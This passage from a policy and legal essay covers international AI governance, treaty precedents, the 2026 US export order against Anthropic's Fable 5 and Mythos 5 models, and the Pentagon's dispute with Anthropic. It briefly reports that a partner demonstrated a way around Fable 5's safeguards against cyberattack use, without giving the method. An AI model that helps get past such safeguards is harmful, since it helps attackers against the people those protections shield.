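A treaty is still law, and some writers doubt that any law can govern AI far more capable than people. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) uses "a-legality" for conduct that a court cannot classify as legal or illegal. A judge can decide whether a company broke the law by copying songs to train a model. But Veitch argues that a system that learns and acts on its own is not a legal person, cannot be deterred by punishment, and can move between countries. He compares applying the law to it with reading a criminal statute to a horse. Dictatorships would have the same trouble, because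 their police could not threaten such a system or rely on its loyalty.

Veitch's comparison with horses weakens his argument. The law imposes no duties on horses, but it makes their owners fence them in and pay for the damage they do. A judge could likewise order a company to switch off a model without deciding whether the model had committed a crime. Veitch accepts that a company's own conduct is either legal or illegal, which gives courts ample grounds to act as long as they can find the company.

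His argument is stronger for a system with no obvious operator, such as AI agents that run on a blockchain and control their own money. Even these need computers that someone owns in some country, so the practical problem is to find the machines and get that country's help. This is a reason for international cooperation, but it doesn't show that law is useless. Veitch's worry about dependence is harder to answer, because a legal power to shut down an AI system would be of little use if hospitals and armies could no longer work without it.

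Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether a superintelligence could legitimately hold a limited public office, such as checking that countries obey a treaty. He finds structural failures on four of his six tests, even assuming that the system tries to do its job and that people have a legal right to override it. Better institutions might fix two of these failures by keeping the system within its mandate and by having several systems check one another. The other two would need new political theory, because citizens could not follow the system's reasons or effectively contest its decisions.

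Rost explains the difficulty by comparing such a system with a central bank. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still question its governor and eventually appoint a new one. Both checks would weaken with a superintelligence, because they depend on people's ability to judge its work.

Critics could say that a nonhuman ruler was bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that the same tests gave mixed results for existing institutions, from central banks to sentencing software. Those results show that the tests can be used to distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superintelligence could ever have passed them.

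Rost's argument is about giving an AI power over people, so it doesn't show that people cannot make laws about AI. It does suggest that the laws that would last are those inspectors could enforce without understanding the model. Such inspectors could not enforce a rule that a model must be "safe", but they could still count chips and measure electricity. If AI may one day be too capable for people to judge, the case for limiting how developers build it becomes stronger.

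### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its secretary of state asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study how to control them. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the committee's expert advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their report, published that March, rejected a ban that relied on inspectors alone. The same plants could produce fuel for power stations or explosives for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended, and nations would keep competing to build the plants.

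The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under license. A government that ran its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing the ones on its territory.

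The report said little about punishment. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the United Nations, and Baruch added penalties for violators. He insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only after the new system was working.

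Baruch presented the plan on June 14, 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. The Soviet government regarded foreign control of its industry as an attack on its sovereignty. It expected the Americans and their allies to outvote it in the new authority, and the veto was its main protection. It also had its own bomb project. Meanwhile, the United States kept making bombs and tested two in the Pacific that July.

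The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed Soviet agreement in the Security Council and never got it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. A softer American offer would probably have failed too, because before the talks began Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb.

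Negotiators of an AI agreement would have one advantage over Baruch. China already has strong AI developers, so an agreement would not require it to give up a technology that only its rival had mastered. But no authority could take control of model weights as it could of a uranium mine. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, because few companies can make them. The dispute over which side must act first could easily return. Washington might want inspections in China before it slowed down, while Beijing might want American chip controls lifted first.

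International ownership has worked among allies, at least formally. Since the 1950s, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has owned the enriched uranium and plutonium in its member countries, while the companies that hold the material keep the right to use it.

### Models for an AI institution

The most familiar proposal is an *inspection agency*. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check it. An AI agency could keep a register of advanced chips, visit data centers and compare their electricity use with the training runs companies had declared.

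The IAEA cannot fine a country or close a plant. Its board can report a violation to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. Inspectors also missed a secret weapons program in Iraq until after the 1991 Gulf War, because they had mostly checked the sites Iraq declared. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, and the five recognized nuclear powers choose which of their sites to open. This is a deeper flaw in the comparison, because an AI agency would mainly have to inspect the two strongest powers.

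A *joint laboratory* would be modeled on CERN, the physics center near Geneva that European governments have run since 1954. Member states would pool money, chips and researchers and share the results. If private labs could carry on as before, the joint laboratory would be one more competitor, and a weak one unless it could match the hundreds of billions of dollars that the largest technology companies invest each year. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed giving such a body the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI. Their proposal comes closest to the Acheson-Lilienthal report, and it raises the same worry about a single project that Forethought raised about merging the American labs.

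Intelsat, an international satellite consortium founded in 1964, offers a more commercial model. Members bought shares and voted in proportion to them. Comsat, a private American company created by Congress, began with about 61 percent. Major decisions also needed votes from members holding another 12.5 percent, so Comsat could block a major decision but not make one alone. Later rules capped any member's vote at 40 percent.

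Forethought has proposed Intelsat as a model for an international AGI project. The American government might accept it because the United States would start with the largest share, and smaller countries would get access and income they could not get alone. China might refuse because of the American share. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded its own network, Intersputnik.

The last model is a *treaty limiting training*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts one that would prohibit large training runs and allow medium-sized ones under inspection. It would also restrict some research, because better algorithms could produce a dangerous model with less computing power. Members would first respond to violations with diplomacy and economic sanctions. The treaty would begin with transparency and add the stricter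 rules in stages.

The limit on computing power is easier to enforce than the limits on research. A large data center needs so much electricity and cooling that a government would struggle to hide it, but a few researchers can work on an algorithm with a whiteboard. The research limits would also raise free speech problems in the United States.

Such a treaty also needs a way to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the closest precedent as START, the arms reduction treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. START was to last 15 years, with five-year extensions, and either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. Six months is a short time to build missiles and submarines, but a country that had kept its chips could start a training run the day the notice expired and might finish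 before its rivals had restarted their own labs. An AI treaty would therefore need a longer notice period or would have to put some chips outside national control.

### What governments agreed in 2026

The United Nations began building shared evidence on AI in 2026. Its scientific panel first met on March 3, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that the panel could give governments a common basis for policy if it balances scientific independence with political legitimacy. The panel released its preliminary report on July 1, days before the first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the panel's concern that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The panel can inform governments but has no power to regulate. Governments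 and companies still disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

After a summit in Washington that September, the United States and China went further on their own, agreeing to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026; Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two sides planned to share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

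President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate to keep AI always under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" but said "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). He also said he opposed strong regulations meant to control and suppress superintelligence.

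An incident channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, which makes it useful even between enemies. But nothing the two governments announced limits training or lets either side inspect the other. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China.

### How the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention

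If the two governments did agree on a treaty, the American constitution would affect what it could contain. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the best guide, because it sends foreign inspectors into private businesses. These inspections are necessary because ordinary companies use many of the same chemicals as weapons makers. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and the ink in ballpoint pens.

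A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, more than four years after the United States signed it, and attached 28 conditions. An AI treaty would also need support from both parties. A president who lacked that support could ask both houses to approve an agreement by simple majorities, which is how Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993. That agreement won 61 votes in the Senate, too few for a treaty. Senators might object to using this method for arms control agreements, which they have usually insisted on considering as treaties.

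The convention's inspectors work for an organization in The Hague. They routinely visit plants that handle certain chemicals, and any member can demand a *challenge inspection* of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The Supreme Court held in 1957 that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights, so the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches still apply. The convention lets a government take account of its constitutional duties on searches and property when it gives inspectors access.

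The Senate's conditions require officials to get a warrant if an owner refuses an inspection. For a routine visit, they need an administrative warrant, which a judge can grant if officials chose the plant under a neutral plan. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that someone has broken the law, and another country's suspicion might not be enough.

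Routine visits to registered data centers would fit these rules well. A surprise visit to a suspected secret lab would be much harder to fit within them, although it would be the best way to detect cheating. Congress could make inspections a condition of a license to train frontier models, but that condition would not cover secret labs because they would not have applied for a license.

Congress weakened the convention further by letting the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and the Senate barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. If an AI treaty let an American president close a Pentagon data center to inspectors, China would surely demand the same exception for its army.

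### Protecting trade secrets

Chemical companies feared that inspectors would steal their formulas. The convention lets a plant cover equipment and limit what inspectors see, as long as it addresses the inspectors' concerns another way. Congress also allowed owners to seek compensation from the United States if the inspectors' actions amounted to a taking of property, which could include disclosing a trade secret.

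An AI company would have more to lose, because an inspector who copied its weights would have the whole product. Inspectors could avoid most of that risk by checking the number of chips, the power supply and records of how long each run lasted. They would need much closer access to enforce limits on research or test whether a model was dangerous, so a treaty that limits only computing power would be easier to reconcile with property rights.

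### *Bond v. United States*

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had gotten her close friend pregnant. Over several months she spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend noticed the chemicals almost every time and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that Congress had passed to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention.

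In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices agreed that Bond's conviction could not stand. Six held that Congress had not clearly meant to turn a local assault, which the states normally handle, into a chemical weapons case. The other three thought that the law covered Bond but that Congress had no power to apply it to her.

The *Bond* majority left in place *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), which held that Congress may pass laws to carry out a valid treaty even where it would otherwise lack the power. An AI treaty would seldom need to rely on *Holland*, because Congress can already regulate large data centers as interstate commerce. *Bond* matters more for how Congress words the law. Prosecutors could use a ban on "any dangerous use of an AI system" to charge a student who had used a chatbot to harass a neighbor. A law that set a computing power threshold would be much safer in court.

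### Binding orders from an international body

An AI agency would have to change its limits often as training methods improved, but American courts do not automatically enforce an international body's decisions. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated the treaty rights of dozens of Mexican prisoners on death row and had to review their cases. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that the ruling was not binding law in American courts and that the president could not make it so on his own.

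A federal appeals court had gone further in 2006, in a case about the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The treaty's members met regularly to decide how much of the pesticide methyl bromide each country could still use. The court treated those later decisions as political commitments that American judges could not enforce. It warned that if the decisions were enforceable, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body, which would raise serious constitutional problems.

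An AI agency that ordered OpenAI to stop a training run would therefore need an American official to give the order legal force. Congress could require the Commerce Department to adopt the agency's new limits by a deadline or publish its reasons for refusing. An American official would then make the final decision, and American courts could review it. But this process would take time and give every American administration a chance to refuse.

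Other constitutions create different obstacles. Germany's allows parliament to transfer sovereign powers to international organizations, though the Federal Constitutional Court enforces limits on such transfers. In China, the legislature's standing committee ratifies important treaties, and getting inspectors into the data centers would be harder than ratification.

Even a treaty that won every approval it needed in Washington could end quickly. President Trump withdrew from a nuclear missile treaty with Russia in 2019 without asking the Senate, and no court has ever stopped a president from leaving a treaty.

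## Whether export law reaches a running AI model

In June 2026, the Commerce Department took two AI models away from users in every country by sending a letter to Anthropic. The department relied on export law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign rivals. Export law clearly covers a machine tool shipped to Shanghai, but it is much less clear that it covers someone in Toronto who types a question to a model running in Virginia, and no court has ruled on that.

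### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It stayed available for a little over three days, Gizmodo reported in *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. Fable 5 was a version of another new model, Mythos 5, with added safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, raised concerns that users could get around those safeguards. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

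Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required the company to get a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Arthur Rothrock runs Legion, a small legal software company that was building its products with Fable 5. He says in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026) that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

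The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated the bypass and that Anthropic refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

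Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It added that US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to every developer.

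Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is a good reason to ask why the government restricted only one company. But it does not prove that the bypass was harmless, since a method that found minor flaws in one test might find worse ones in another. Commerce did not publish its assessment, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards.

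### The two legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs an export license. Commerce can send such letters without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used them fairly regularly to stop American chip companies from dealing with particular customers in China. The order to Anthropic was broader and applied to foreigners everywhere.

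Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a Commerce regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22. It lets the department require a license for any item under the export rules if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities give the department a factual basis for that worry, but says the department has never before used such grounds to require a license for every foreigner in the world.

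The government's best answer would be that a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a customer in Canada. That is a good reason to check foreign customers' identities, but a poor one for cutting off people Anthropic already knew, such as its own staff.

The other ground is a statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which provides for interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The statute lists notice to a single company as an example of such a control, which helps the government. But it covers only technologies that federal agencies have already identified together, through a process that includes public notice and comment. Commerce sent its letter three days after Fable's release, so it can hardly have held a public comment period on Fable itself. The department would have to show that agencies had identified this kind of AI through an earlier process.

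### Whether a chat is a release

Both grounds require an export. Sending an item out of the country is an export, and so is releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which is called a *deemed export*. Under Commerce's rules, a release happens when a foreign national inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or when someone shares it with them in speech or writing. If an Indian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office opened the file containing Fable's weights, that would probably be a deemed export to India.

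Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an ordinary chat is different because the user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. When Commerce revised its rules in 2016, it said that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release. Mayer Brown also points to Commerce advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated the remote use of cloud software as outside export law if the user received no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and they were still on the department's website in June 2026.

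Commerce might reply that AI models are different because of *distillation*, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this risk, because it has accused the Chinese lab DeepSeek of extracting its models' abilities this way. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Skilled people can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet under the rules, giving a foreigner object code in the United States is not a deemed export.

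That comparison works well for a customer who asks a few dozen questions a day, but less well for a lab that sends millions of prompts to copy the model. The Commerce Department could, however, restrict such a lab by name.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill was still pending on June 30, according to Mayer Brown. The law firm and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as evidence that current law does not cover remote use. A judge would probably give that evidence only modest weight, because legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have.

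### Weights, outputs and access

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control, and the strength of its legal case depends on which one it was.

Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because they are a file of technical information and sending that file to a data center in Dubai would be an export in the ordinary sense. President Biden's administration put some model weights on the export control list in January 2025, and President Trump's administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department can still control unlisted weights by letter, because section 744.22 applies to any item subject to the export rules.

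But Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers when customers used the model. A control on the weights would therefore have affected only foreign employees with access to them. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and eventually make it hard for American labs to hire the foreign researchers they depend on.

Dangerous outputs are a harder case. The export rules define technology as information needed to develop or use certain items, and they cover some software for cyberattacks. If Fable gave a user in Moscow working instructions for building such software, the answer might be an export. The user would have the instructions, so there would be no need to argue about whether a release had occurred.

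This theory could support an order to block that kind of answer. It could support a ban on all answers to foreigners only if Anthropic's filters were so unreliable that nothing less would work, and the two sides disputed whether they were. The theory is also hard to use because the letter named two models but no type of output and, as Mayer Brown notes, did not say which controlled items the models would help anyone make.

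A ban on all foreign access has the weakest legal basis. All of Legion's software developers except Rothrock work in Canada, and they used Fable to build tools for drafting court papers. To stop them, Commerce had to treat any use of the model as an export, whatever the user asked. Under current law, the department can plausibly control weights and perhaps some outputs, but probably not access alone. The Remote Access Security Act would give it much stronger authority to control access, at least for models it had already brought under the export rules.

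The Harvard Law Review essay considers whether the government could have used sanctions under IEEPA, the 1977 emergency powers law. The Treasury already uses that law to ban some cloud services to Russia, so remote access would be less of an obstacle. The essay still finds this route legally weaker, partly because IEEPA exempts informational materials. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, which let Commerce act within hours.

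### An order without review

Even a company with a strong argument might not get a ruling on it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its sections on judicial review. A company can still claim that the department violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers. But in a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said claims that an agency acted outside its powers rarely succeed. The Court's 2024 ruling against deferring to agencies also rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, so it may help exporters less than other companies.

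Legion sued anyway, and on June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to suspend the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that Fable was informational material. The government withdrew the order a week later, Legion dropped the case, and no judge ruled on the department's theory. Lutnick had written on June 26 that he reserved the right to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed. Another company could still receive the same kind of letter, and it would have no precedent to cite against it.

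Congress made little more progress. On June 18, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process the statute requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could resume.

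In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler denied acting on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, so they could have examined a request from Anthropic to serve a single hospital in France, but Commerce did not need their review to issue an order that cut off hundreds of millions of people.

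Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy now arrives in private letters to individual companies. Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

If the flaw was as dangerous as Sacks said, the order's speed was valuable, because attackers could have used the flaw long before a normal rulemaking ended. But both models were offline on the night of June 12, so the immediate danger had passed and there was time for a hearing. Officials negotiated with Anthropic instead, and Rothrock says Legion never learned what criteria the government used to cut off or restore its access.

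### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed *Executive Order 14409*, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Federal Register, 2026), which relies on developers' cooperation. Under the order, the National Security Agency tests a model's hacking abilities with a classified method and decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else gets it. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" who can use the model early.

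Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the president had little choice but to make the system voluntary, because the order names no statute that would let him require licenses. It also notes, as many news reports did not, that the 30 days run until the trusted partners get the model, and that the order sets no deadline for releasing it to the public. In principle, a developer and the government could agree to keep a model among their chosen partners indefinitely.

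OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar process before the framework existed. On June 26, the day Lutnick let some organizations use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and called the arrangement a "short-term step" toward wider release. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the request as pressure. No public order required OpenAI to agree, but its main rival had just lost two models overnight.

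Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also describes it as de facto licensing. Kessler's testimony at the July hearing is some of the best evidence for this view. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next lab to come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

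This system still differs from a license because a developer can ignore the framework without breaking the law. If Commerce responded with another export letter, the developer could challenge the weak legal theory behind it. Few would want to, because a model can lose much of its commercial lead in the months a lawsuit takes. The threat of a letter can therefore work even if a court would eventually strike the letter down.

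The largest companies may also like the arrangement, which would explain why they have objected so little. Just Security argues that leading developers can use it to strengthen their position, since they help write the rules and choose who gets early access. Opposition has come from both left and right. *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, from the free-market think tank CEI, praised the order for rejecting licensing but raised concerns about officials helping to select trusted partners. More than 25 organizations later asked the White House to publish the framework, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. Officials had previewed it with selected companies but not with most smaller and open-source developers.

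### The lawsuit for the text

The White House finished the framework by August 1 but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who would count as a trusted partner, or whether any foreign government could. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) calls the system a "secret de facto regulatory regime" and argues that courts cannot review action they cannot identify.

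On October 30 the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the list of 30 withheld records, totaling 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework itself, dated July 31. The only record the government cited for its legal authority is a draft executive order from May, which it withheld as privileged.

The other 28 are messages to AI labs, nearly all emails, naming the partners that officials had cleared to use a model before its release. The earliest is dated June 25, five weeks before the framework was finished. These messages are stronger evidence for the critics than anything in the executive order, because they show officials approving a private company's customers by name.

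The government says that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security". The exemption it cites covers only properly classified records, yet in August a White House official reportedly described the framework as unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials can sometimes classify a record after someone has requested it, but here they would have to justify classifying a text they had already shown to private companies. A judge can still order the framework's release. When the government answered Protect Democracy's request, it had already spent four months clearing partners for early access to new models.

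## Whether the government may punish or compel an AI company

The Commerce Department withdrew its June export order before any judge ruled on it. By the end of September 2026, two federal courts had decided the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in opposite ways. Anthropic accepted that the military may choose its own suppliers. The courts disagreed about what else officials may do to a company that turns down their terms.

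### The demand and the refusal

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed in detail, and most of its account is undisputed. The military used a special version, Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks a target without a person deciding. Despite those two limits, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

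That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

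Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on February 24, 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", then set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. He said that if Anthropic had not accepted the clause by then, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because a government would not normally force a company it suspects of sabotage to supply its military.

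Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then posted that his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. That ban would have stopped Boeing, for example, from buying Claude for its payroll office. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

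### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that let officials keep a supplier out of certain government technology. Their wording differs in ways that mattered later.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
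| Notice to the company | The statute requires none | Before the decision, or afterwards if the security need is urgent |
| Where the company sues | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |

Under either law, the official must also find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to file two lawsuits, which it did on March 9. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's actions in her case on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law. The judges weighed a financial risk to "a single private company" against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on June 3,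 according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

On August 27, Judge Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on almost all of its claims. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit rejected the company's challenge by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

### What counts as a supply-chain risk

Lin read the 2010 law as covering covert acts such as hacking, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. She wrote that, under the government's reading, a supplier could become a potential adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or bargaining stubbornly.

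She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Neither its files nor the six identical notices Hegseth sent to congressional committees discussed a less intrusive measure. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic.

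Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. Neither word requires a bad motive, so the majority asked "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the key passages in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

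Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the passages CCIA quotes, she read the 2018 law as aimed at "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Clearinghouse summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition, but these passages mean the opposite. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Courthouse News.

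Both courts could be right about the statutes they interpreted, since "any person" is broader than "an adversary". But Henderson's reading of the 2018 law seems better. Judges usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the words before it, and a restriction stated openly in a contract has little in common with sabotage. Under the majority's definitions, a satellite company that limited how the Pentagon could use its pictures might also be a supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when the words of the statute point to other threats.

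The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, replies that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology can create an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. That risk is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it is weaker evidence that Congress meant a law about sabotage to cover hard bargaining.

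### Two readings of the evidence

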